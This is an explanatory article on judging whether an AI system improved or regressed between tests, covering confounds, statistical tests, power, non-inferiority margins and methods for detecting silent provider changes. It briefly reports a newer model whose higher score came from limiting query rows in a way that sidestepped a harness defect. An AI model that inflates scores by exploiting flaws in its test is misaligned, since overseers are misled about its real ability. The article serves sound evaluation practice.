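# Before-and-after comparisons of AI systems: when they show that a system improved or regressed

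## What a before-and-after comparison claims

In a before-and-after comparison, someone takes results for an AI system, or for successive versions of it, from two or more times and infers that the system became better or worse. For example, a company might rerun its test questions after updating its customer-service bot, a developer might publish a new model's score beside the old model's, or a safety agency might compare the crash rates of cars with driver-assistance software before and after an update.

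The inference fails when something else changed over the same period and could have produced the difference. Statisticians call such a factor a confound. In comparisons of AI systems, it could be the wording of the prompt, the date, the test questions, the marking method, the people who use the system, or chance. The problem is older than AI, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from education researchers, who met it when they tested pupils, changed the teaching and tested the same pupils again.

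### The parts of a system and of its test

Suppose an airline runs a customer-service bot. In March it puts 500 stored questions to the bot, which answers 400 of them acceptably, a score of 80%. In June the airline repeats the exercise and the bot manages 370, or 74%. (The airline and its figures are invented.)

The bot runs on a model, which uses a large set of numbers called weights to turn incoming text into a reply. Training has fixed these weights. The airline rents the model from a provider. It may have requested a snapshot, a dated version that the provider says will not change, or used the model's general name, which lets the provider substitute a newer version without the airline doing anything. The airline also puts a system prompt before every customer's message. This text, which customers usually don't see, might tell the bot to quote the refund policy and pass angry callers to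 a person. Customers interact with the whole deployed system, which consists of the model, system prompt, settings, serving software, tools (such as a booking database) and filters, so the bot's answers can change even if the weights stay the same.

The test includes a harness, which is the software that presents the questions, gives the model its tools and collects the answers. It also includes a grader, which is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether an answer is acceptable. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that one task can have several graders. If the airline has one grader for the refund amount and another for tone, the "74%" depends partly on how the airline combines their results.

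"Harness" has two meanings that are easily confused. In software testing, where the word comes from, it covers the scripts and infrastructure that run code under controlled, observable conditions, according to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026). More recently, engineers have also used it for the software that lets a model act as an agent, calling tools and working through many steps. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, distinguishes an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to run it against tasks, from an agent harness, which wraps a model to make it act. In the airline example, the evaluation harness is part of the test and the agent harness is part of the deployed system. The two are hard to keep separate in practice because many tests supply both. For this reason, *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a test suite for agents that analyse biological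 data, does not rank individual models and treats its scores as the joint performance of a model and its harness.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The bot got worse between March and June" can mean that the scores differ, that the system changed, that the change caused the difference, or that customers are now worse off. People move from one of these claims to the next without noticing, but each requires additional evidence.

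The airline can show that the scores differ by subtracting one from the other. But a model's output varies from run to run, so two tests of the same bot on the same afternoon would rarely give the same total. The airline has to know how large that variation is before it treats 30 fewer correct answers as a difference worth explaining.

A before-and-after comparison needs evidence other than scores to show that the system changed, such as version identifiers, a log of edits to the system prompt, or a notice from the provider. An airline chatbot's scores can fall because the airline replaced the grader, even if the chatbot stayed the same. They can also hold steady through a large change if gains on baggage questions offset losses on refunds. Because providers update models silently, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) tells researchers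 to record collection dates and model specifications.

Showing that an update caused a change in scores takes more evidence. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, the standard textbook on the subject, take three conditions from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill: the cause came before the effect, the two are related, and no other plausible explanation for the effect remains. An update in May followed by a lower score in June easily meets the first condition and loosely meets the second. Nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the third. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* gives an example, which comes from a vendor of evaluation tools and serves only as an illustration. A newer model scored higher than its predecessor on a test that involved database queries. It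 had started limiting the number of rows each query returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. Once an Anthropic engineer repaired the harness, much of the gain disappeared, so greater skill explained little of the original difference in scores.

Whether customers are better or worse off is a separate question, because the test didn't involve them. To answer it, the airline would need to know that its 500 questions resemble the ones customers ask and that its grader gives higher scores to answers that meet customers' needs. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking task, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The answer solved the user's problem but failed the test as written, so a comparison using that grader would have counted it against the system. Customers can also become worse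 off without any change to the system, for instance if the airline changes its refund policy and the bot keeps quoting the old one.

Engineers use the word "regression" for a real loss of performance or safety after a change. A lower score is a reason to look for a regression, but the airline can't conclude that there was one until it has shown that the change caused the lower score. Whether the loss matters depends on the customers.

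### The score that would have occurred anyway

The causal claim depends on the counterfactual, which is the score the bot would have gotten in June if nobody had changed it. The airline does not have that number. Shadish and his co-authors define an effect as the difference between what did happen and what would have happened.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote this as a formula. For a unit *u*, which can be a pupil, a machine or a bot, let *Yt(u)* be the result if the unit receives the treatment and *Yc(u)* the result if it receives the alternative. The causal effect is

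*Yt(u)* − *Yc(u)*.

Nobody can observe both values on the same unit, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. He also insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative. "The effect of the June version" is incomplete until the airline adds "compared with the March version" or "compared with the March version under the new prompt".

In the airline's case *Yt* is the 74% it observed in June. Call the missing June score, the one without the change, *C*. Then the observed fall splits into two parts:

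74 − 80 = (74 − *C*) + (*C* − 80).

The first bracket is the effect of the change, and the second is the effect of everything else that differed between March and June. If *C* is 80, the change lowered the score by six points. If the grader became stricter in April and *C* is 75, the change lowered it by one point. If *C* is 70, the change raised the score by four points, even though the published score fell. The two published figures are equally consistent with all three cases.

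*C* can't be assumed to equal the starting value. *Quasi-Experimental Research*, a university textbook chapter, cites Michael Posternak and Ivan Miller's review of depression treatment studies, in which patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15% on average before receiving any treatment. A clinic that credited its therapy with all of its patients' improvement would probably have included some that would have happened without it.

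The simple comparison is still sound if two assumptions described by Holland hold. Temporal stability means that the result under the old condition does not depend on when one measures it, so *C* really is 80. Causal transience means that the first condition and the first measurement do not affect the second measurement. Testing a light switch normally satisfies both assumptions, but temporal stability fails if the light was already flickering by itself.

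A snapshot with fixed weights is like the switch in that it does not tire or mature, and a test in March normally leaves it unchanged. But the 80% came from the deployed system, the harness, the grader and the questions together, so temporal stability has to hold for all of them. Software does offer a way to estimate *C* that clinics don't have. If the airline kept a working copy of the March bot, it can run that copy in June, with June's questions and June's grader, and get a close approximation to the missing score.

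### The classic threats, and which of them apply to a model

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963), a survey written for education researchers, is the best-known catalogue of what can go wrong. It separates internal validity (whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment) from external validity (which other people and settings the result extends to). Campbell and Stanley used the before-and-after study of a single group as a "bad example" to show how internal validity fails. They drew it as O1 X O2, for observation, treatment, observation. The table gives six of their threats, with an equivalent of each for the airline's bot and what happens to each when the model's weights do not change.

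| Threat | Meaning | Equivalent for an AI system | With fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Another event between the two measurements | The airline changes its refund rules in May, so stored answers go out of date | Applies |
| Maturation | The subjects alter with the mere passage of time | The bot's store of remembered conversations grows | No simple counterpart in the model |
| Testing | Taking the first test affects the second score | March's questions find their way into the training data of June's model | No simple counterpart in the model |
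| Instrumentation | The measuring instrument or the markers change | The airline switches to a newer model as its grader | Applies |
| Statistical regression | Subjects chosen for extreme scores drift back towards the average | The team retests only the questions that the bot failed | Applies |
| Selection | The groups differ before any treatment | June's customers come from a newly opened route | Applies to data from live use |

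Campbell and Stanley illustrate "history", the effect of outside events during a study, with a 1940 study that measured students' attitudes while they read Nazi propaganda. France fell during the study, and the news probably changed the students' attitudes more than the reading did. They add that physical scientists can often use the same design safely, because a laboratory can shut out outside events almost completely. An AI model on the tester's own machine, with stored questions and a fixed marking program, is nearly as isolated, but a bot that searches the live web through a provider's servers is far more exposed to outside changes.

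Instrumentation covers human graders as well as machines. Essay graders may grow stricter or more tired between one batch and the next, so Campbell and Stanley suggest shuffling the two batches together so that graders cannot tell which came first. An airline that stored its bot's March answers could easily shuffle them with the June answers before grading.

Statistical regression is easily confused with regression in the engineers' sense, which is a real loss of performance. It occurs because an extreme score usually contains some luck. In Campbell and Stanley's artificial data, the whole group averages 10 and the correlation between the first and second tests is 0.50. Pupils who scored 7 on the first test average 8.5 on the second, halfway back to the mean, although nobody learned anything. Pupils who scored 7 on the second test appear to have declined since the first. The airline's bot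 would likewise seem to improve if the airline retested only its 100 failures from March, some of which the bot would get right by luck, and to get worse if it retested only its 400 successes. The same effect can make a software fix look more effective than it is when the fix follows a bad run of accidents.

Maturation and testing effects do not apply to a model with fixed weights, because both require the subject itself to change. Unlike a pupil, such a model does not retain the first test, though a deployed system that saves past conversations may. The airline's engineers also remember the test. If they spend April adjusting the system prompt until the system answers the 500 questions correctly, June's score benefits from that practice even though the model has not changed. Within a long conversation, earlier answers also remain in the text the model reads and can affect later ones.

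Comparisons of AI systems also face a threat that classroom comparisons don't, because a provider can replace the model without changing its name. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, calls this version-drift confounding. A hidden update between two waves of data collection makes a difference between models look like the effect of a treatment. Whether a change of model counts as a threat or as the treatment depends on what the researcher is studying. The airline may want to know the effect of the new model itself. *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (2026) describes a teaching tool that used GPT-3 in the first experiment and GPT-4 in the second. The researchers classed the switch as an instrumentation threat and reported the two experiments separately, without comparing them.

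### Capability and behaviour

Even a well-controlled comparison that finds a decline does not by itself show whether the system's capability or its behaviour got worse. Capability is what a system can do when someone prompts it well, and behaviour is what it does by default with the prompt it happens to receive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this distinction in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, their contribution to a 2023 dispute over whether OpenAI's GPT-4 had deteriorated. In their account, a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the expensive first stage. Fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage that developers repeat often, mostly shapes behaviour and can bring out or suppress a capability. Developers now also rely on later training to add skill, so the two stages are less clearly divided than they were, but the distinction between capability and behaviour still holds.

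A single score does not show whether it reflects the model's ability or the way the model was tested. Lin cites tests in which GPT-4 gave no definite answer when asked directly whether a character in a story knew something, but answered correctly when asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or did not know. The first wording alone would have suggested that the model lacked the ability. Other apparent reasoning failures may have come from limits on output length, as one critic argued about a set of puzzle experiments that Lin also discusses.

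Suppose the airline rewrites its system prompt for the June bot and the score climbs to 81%. This would show that the model still had the capability and that its behaviour had changed. The airline's engineers would then know to fix the prompt rather than the model, but this doesn't help a customer who received a wrong refund figure in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about businesses that build on a provider's model. If a business has tuned a workflow to the model's old behaviour, a change in behaviour breaks it just as surely as a loss of ability would. With a dangerous skill, the concern is the capability that remains. A lower score may mean only that the model now refuses the standard wording of the request, while another wording would still bring out the skill.

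## Differences produced by chance

Before the airline looks for a reason its bot's score fell from 80% to 74%, it can calculate how large a gap chance alone tends to produce on 500 questions.

### Why an unchanged system gets different scores

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. The bot may therefore quote the right refund in one run and the wrong one in the next.

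Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, a system often gives different answers to the same prompt. This happens because computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding can change the last digits. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 from left to right, but to 0.6 if the computer adds the last two numbers first. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of addition depends partly on the shape of the batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digits can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the reply then builds on a different word.

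The number format and the hardware can also change a model's outputs. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different outputs from the same model and prompt on the same hardware by switching between two 16-bit formats. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) recommends 32-bit numbers, which take more memory but removed nearly all of the variation that rounding caused when the type or number of processors changed.

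These numerical effects change individual answers more than they change the total score. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested one mid-sized model on a multiple-choice exam and found that changing the batch size, number format or processor moved its accuracy with a standard deviation of roughly half a percent of the average score. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) found that changing the batch size from 32 to 8 switched 4.2% of items between correct and incorrect. This share is called churn, and most of the switches cancel out in the total. When they held the whole setup fixed, the model reproduced its answers exactly, so anyone who runs the model on their own machine can avoid this variation. The airline rents its model, so it doesn't control the batches.

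Small differences compound over an agent's many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents in twelve configurations, ten times each, on the same 500 programming tasks, changing nothing between runs. Within each configuration, the best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. One agent at temperature zero averaged 22.3%, but its runs ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Several configurations had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs, which implies that two runs of the same agent would differ by three points or more about one time in six.

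The last source of chance is the choice of questions. The airline's 500 questions are a sample of what customers might ask, and another reasonable 500 would have produced a different score even if the bot's answers never varied. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this data noise, and calls the variation in a bot's answers prediction noise. Data noise can be ignored only if the fixed list of questions is all that matters, as in a driving theory test whose questions are public. The airline cares about everything customers might ask, so it has to count both kinds of noise.

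### Comparing two totals

The standard error describes how far a score typically falls from the value the system would get over an endless supply of similar questions. For a score *p* on *n* questions, each marked right or wrong, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

At 80% on 500 questions this comes to 1.8 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide written at Anthropic for people who test language models, gives the standard error of the difference between two independent runs as

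√(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Dividing the difference by this number gives *z*, the difference measured in standard errors. By convention, people call a difference statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. An unchanged system would produce a difference that large in 5% of comparisons.

The airline's fall from 80% to 74% has a *z* of 2.3, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one comparison in 40. If the June score had been 77%, or 385 correct answers, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points and *z* would be about 1.2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval, the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from a loss of 8.1 points to a gain of 2.1. A real fall can be this small (Anthropic has reported a 3% drop in its own testing), so the airline would want a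 more precise comparison.

### Comparing question by question

Because the bot answered the same 500 questions in both months, a paired comparison can measure the change more precisely without any extra questions. Most of the variation in a score comes from some questions being harder than others, and the hard questions were hard in both months. Pairing the answers to each question removes that shared variation.

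The usual tool is a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Let *b* be the number of questions that the bot got right in March and wrong in June, and *c* the number that went the other way. Questions with the same result both times drop out. If the bot has not changed, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and the standard deviation of *b* − *c* is √(*b* + *c*). So

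*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

If a system falls from 400 to 385 correct answers on the same questions, the number of answers that changed from right to wrong (*b*) exceeds the number that changed from wrong to right (*c*) by 15. The fewer answers that changed in total, the stronger the evidence that the system regressed.

| Analysis of a fall from 80% to 77% | Right, then wrong (*b*) | Wrong, then right (*c*) | *z* | Two-sided *p* | 95% interval for the change, in points |
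|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | not used | not used | 1.2 | 0.25 | −8.1 to +2.1 |
| Paired, 65 flips | 40 | 25 | 1.9 | 0.06 | −6.1 to +0.1 |
| Paired, 35 flips | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.01 | −5.3 to −0.7 |

The same pair of published scores can therefore be weak or fairly good evidence of a change, and nobody can tell which from the totals. To find out, the airline needs to have kept its March answers, or at least a record of which ones it marked correct.

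The formula is a poor approximation when there are few flips. The free software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), made for such comparisons, uses exact coin-toss probabilities for fewer than 25 flips and applies a small correction for 25 or more. With the correction, the *p*-values in the two paired rows rise to about 0.08 and 0.02.

Asking each question several times and averaging the marks also removes some of the prediction noise. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice cuts the variance of a score by a third, and asking it four times cuts the variance by half. Further repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the sample of questions stays the same. The gain can be bigger for a paired comparison. For a model scoring about 50% on a coding test with 164 problems, Wang found that the smallest detectable difference was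 11 points for an unpaired comparison, 8 for a paired one, and 2 to 4 for a paired one with averaged answers. The repeated answers to a question have to go into the analysis as one average, because counting them as separate questions makes the error bars far too small.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to reduce chance differences, unless the system runs at temperature zero in real use. Doing so changes the behaviour under test and may also increase the part of the variance that repetition cannot remove. A model with a 60% chance of getting a true-or-false question right will always get it right at temperature zero, and one with a 40% chance will always get it wrong. In Miller's example, this triples that part of the variance.

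### How many questions a test needs

Before running a test, the airline can work out whether it has a reasonable chance of noticing the loss it is worried about. That chance is the test's power, and 80% is the customary target. To count as significant, the observed fall has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true fall has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the line, or 2.8 in total. Rearranging gives

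*n* = 7.85 × *v* / *δ*²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 (before rounding), *δ* is the fall to be detected and *v* is the variance that each question contributes to the difference.

For an unpaired comparison of 80% with 77%, *v* is 0.16 + 0.177 = 0.337. The airline therefore needs about 2,900 questions in each run. With its 500 questions, it would detect a true three-point fall only about one time in five.

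For a paired comparison, *v* is close to the share of questions that flip. Zahran and colleagues found a median churn of 6.6% when they changed only the date in the prompt. At that rate, detecting the same fall takes about 570 questions. Testing a new version will normally take more, because it will flip more answers than a new date does. Wang's results from many pairs of different models suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the share of flips is about *p*(1 − *p*), or 16% for a bot that scores 80%. Detecting the fall then takes about 1,400 questions, still less than half the unpaired number.

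Both figures fall with the square of the effect, so halving the loss to be detected takes four times as many questions.

### Three attempts in ten, then six in ten

Some tests are too expensive to run hundreds of times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network for testing cybersecurity skills. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the test in 3 of 10 attempts. A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed it in 6 of 10.

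The normal approximation behind *z* is unreliable with counts this small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it usually gives error bars that are much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting possible outcomes. The two checkpoints had 9 successes in 20 attempts altogether. If they were equally capable, those successes could have fallen among the 20 attempts in 167,960 equally likely ways. In 31,060 of these, or 18.5%, the first checkpoint gets three successes or fewer. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a *p*-value of 0.37, which means that two equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time.

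AISI had other grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger. That checkpoint also finished a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. This result also favors the newer checkpoint but isn't conclusive either (if the earlier checkpoint had failed ten attempts at that range, the *p*-value would be 0.21). AISI also records how many of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" each attempt reached, which gives more information than a pass or a fail. If only full completions are counted, the power formula gives a minimum of 40 attempts with each checkpoint to detect a true rise from 30% to 60%.

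A 95% interval for the difference, built for small samples, runs from 12 points worse to 60 points better, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that the two checkpoints are equally capable.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show "no regression"

A small enough test finds no significant difference between almost any two systems. This is a problem when someone wants to show that an update did no harm, because a less sensitive test is more likely to give a reassuring result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a small model that refused 87% of a set of harmful requests before further training on harmless medical advice and 79% afterward. The set had only 35 requests, and the smallest change it could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points, so the eight-point drop could have been chance. A developer could accurately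 report "no significant change in refusals" from such a test, but the result would be very weak evidence that refusals had held steady.

To show that the June bot is no worse, the airline first chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it will still count as "no worse". It then assumes that the bot is worse by at least that margin, rather than assuming no change, and checks whether the data rule this out. The data rule it out if the whole 95% interval for the change lies above minus the margin.

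Suppose the June bot gets 398 questions right instead of 400, with 20 answers changing from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. McNemar's *z* is 0.3, far from significant, and the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.0. If the airline had set a margin of three points, this result shows that the new bot is no worse by that standard, but with a margin of two points the test is inconclusive. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares decision models against a two-point margin, labels such results "no difference detected" and never treats them as evidence that two methods are equivalent.

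Evaluators have to choose the margin before they see the data, because anyone who sees the interval first can choose a margin just wide enough to pass. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing it on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, rather than on a round number. Narrower margins require more questions. If 6.6% of questions flip and there is no true difference, an 80% chance of passing requires about 580 questions at a margin of three points, 1,300 at two points and 5,200 at one.

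A loss can be statistically significant and still fall within a non-inferiority margin. If a test with 20,000 questions and the same rate of flips finds a fall of half a point, the interval runs from −0.9 to −0.1 points. The loss is significant because the interval excludes zero, but even the largest loss in the interval is under one point, so an airline with a one-point margin could reasonably ship the update.

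Developers rarely do any of this. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, one whose weights take up less memory, performs as well as the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also compared two compression methods on 1,000 maths problems and found that their accuracies differed by 0.58 points. One compressed model alone solved 9.1% of the problems, and the other alone solved 8.5%. Showing that two such models are within two points of each other in either direction, which is called equivalence, would take about 2,730 problems. In 128 of 145 public comparisons where the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, the two models answered different questions correctly. A non-inferiority test on total accuracy does not detect these differences.

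### Many tests and repeated looks

The 5% threshold applies to a single comparison, so a developer that runs an unchanged model through 20 independent benchmarks has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Kaplan checked for such false positives by having each of 40 versions of two models answer the same questions twice. The interval for the difference between a model and itself excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected at the 5% threshold, and either result published alone would have looked like drift.

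The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method tends to miss fewer real differences. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by the number of comparisons, the second by one fewer, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. Chandrahas applied it to the scores of nine models on MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Nine models give 36 pairwise comparisons. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three (of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after the correction, although each would have been without it. Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test, and a paired one might have separated some of these models.

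Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real losses easier to miss. With 20 benchmarks and a significance threshold of 0.25% for each, a test needs nearly twice as many questions to keep its 80% power. A team checking for a dangerous regression may prefer to accept false alarms and investigate them. But if it searches 20 benchmarks for one that fell, it can't validly report that one with an uncorrected *p*-value.

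Testing repeatedly on one benchmark also makes false alarms more likely. An airline that tests its bot every week and raises an alarm at the 5% threshold has about a 40% chance of a false alarm within ten weeks, if the tests are independent. A team that adds questions to a single comparison and checks after each batch runs a similar risk, because it may stop as soon as the result is significant. Five equally spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. The airline can fix the number of tests beforehand and divide the threshold among them, or it can rerun both versions on fresh questions after an alarm and rely only on the second result.

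### Questions that resemble one another

The formulas so far treat each question as independent evidence. But test-writers often produce questions in groups, such as several about one passage or ten wordings of one complaint, and a system that fails one question in a group tends to fail the others. Miller recomputed standard errors for Anthropic models to account for this grouping. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. On another reading test, with about three questions per passage, it was only 10% larger.

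The standard adjustment multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of questions per group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured *ρ* on two real benchmarks. For school maths problems generated from templates it was 0.74, so knowing how a model did on one version of a problem said most of what there was to know about the other versions. The score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each came from its own template and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. Confidence intervals that ignored the templates should have contained the true score 95% of the time and did so 51% of the time. For programming tasks from the same code repository, *ρ* was just 0.037.

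If the airline's 500 questions are 50 situations in ten wordings each, they are equivalent to about 65 independent questions when *ρ* is 0.74 and about 375 when *ρ* is 0.037. In a paired comparison, *ρ* should measure how strongly the results for different wordings of the same situation change together when the bot changes. The airline can account for this correlation by using the average change for each situation, or by resampling whole situations when it computes the interval. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) similarly extends the non-inferiority test to grouped data.

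Error bars also leave out variation from anything the tester kept fixed. If the airline always uses one AI grader with one set of instructions, its standard error doesn't account for the possibility that another reasonable grader would have marked the answers differently. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated this missing error for tasks that involve judging safety and political ideology, and found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding more questions doesn't reduce this kind of error. Messing found that the usual confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of judgements grew, because they kept narrowing around a figure that depended on the grader.

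## Whether the system changed, and which part of it

Suppose the airline has ruled out chance as the reason its bot scored lower in June. It still doesn't know whether the bot itself changed. The airline can't find out from the model's name, because a provider can change almost everything that produces an answer and keep the name.

### The layers under one product name

When people say that a model changed, they usually mean its weights. A provider can train the weights further, store them with fewer digits to save memory, or replace them with another model's. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites the public changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers who didn't read the changelog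 would have kept requesting the old model by name.

The serving software and hardware that run the model's weights include the processors, the compiler that translates the model's code for them, and the routing software that picks a server for each request. Default settings fill in whatever the user leaves unspecified, such as the temperature or how much the model reasons before replying. The system prompt is the easiest layer to edit, because it is ordinary text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

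Context handling determines which earlier messages, documents and reasoning the model receives again at each turn of a conversation. It can differ between customers of the same model. For example, Anthropic's rule on "preserved thinking", which concerns a model's earlier reasoning, covers only accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. Filters block some requests and replies. If the airline's provider tightened a filter on payment details, some correct refund answers would stop reaching customers even though the model still wrote them.

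A snapshot is meant to keep only the model constant, so the other layers can still change, including the program on the user's computer. That program can change quickly. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists one new version on 17 April 2026 and another the next day.

### How outsiders detect a silent change

Outsiders see only a system's replies, so they have to infer from them whether the system changed. They could rerun a benchmark every few hours, but this is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

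Log-probability tracking, a method from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, uses a much cheaper signal. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities that the model computed for its next token. These log-probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next because of the rounding described earlier, but their averages stay the same unless something in the system changes.

1. Every hour, a program sends the endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a particular model) the single letter "x". It asks for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.
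2. The program compares the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. For each token *i* it averages the log-probability within each window, which gives *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*. It then averages the gaps over all *n* tokens: *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|.
3. It reports a suspected change if *S* is at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average (taken over 100 values) and is also greater than 1.0.

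An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. This condition screens out small shifts, and the 12-standard-deviation condition screens out endpoints that are always noisy. In laboratory trials on open models, the underlying test could detect a single step of further training on one example. Hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions every hour.

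The researchers followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints (about 15% of the total). The rate varied a lot between providers. Fireworks had nine suspected changes on 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none on 19. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download, so publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that a host's version will stay the same.

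No provider confirmed a change. The researchers had asked some of them about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The false-alarm rate in live use is therefore unknown. The strict threshold should keep it low, but it probably also excluded many small changes from the count of 37.

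Log-probability tracking works only where the provider returns log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. Their 2026 method needs only the text of the reply. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it alternates between the two. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing. To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that get different replies. They then collect 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference and check three new replies to each prompt against it every day.

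Over 23 days this method found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints, including the Mistral substitution that Together AI had announced. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the best earlier method that uses only replies. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method detected changes at a rate of 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. But the two studies used different methods, thresholds and sets of endpoints, so the higher rate doesn't show that providers now change their systems more often.

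An alarm from either method means that the distribution of replies shifted, but it doesn't show a regression. In one of the 37 suspected changes, on a small model hosted by Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. An improvement, such as repairing a fault, can also shift the distribution and set off an alarm.

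An alarm doesn't show which layer changed either. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a reseller is serving the model it advertises. The test asks the model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters or colours, and compares the pattern of its choices with a stored reference. It was good at telling 16 models apart, but it also raised alarms when only a model's configuration differed. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, every large change of configuration, such as a new persona in the system prompt, set off the test in all 100 audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive to small changes, such as a neutral system prompt, which set off the test in at most 31% of audits. To learn whether customers are worse off, the airline would still have to test the bot on refund questions.

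### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

In August 2025, a growing number of users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the serving layer.

The first bug began on 5 August, when routing software sent 0.8% of the requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that would accept much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

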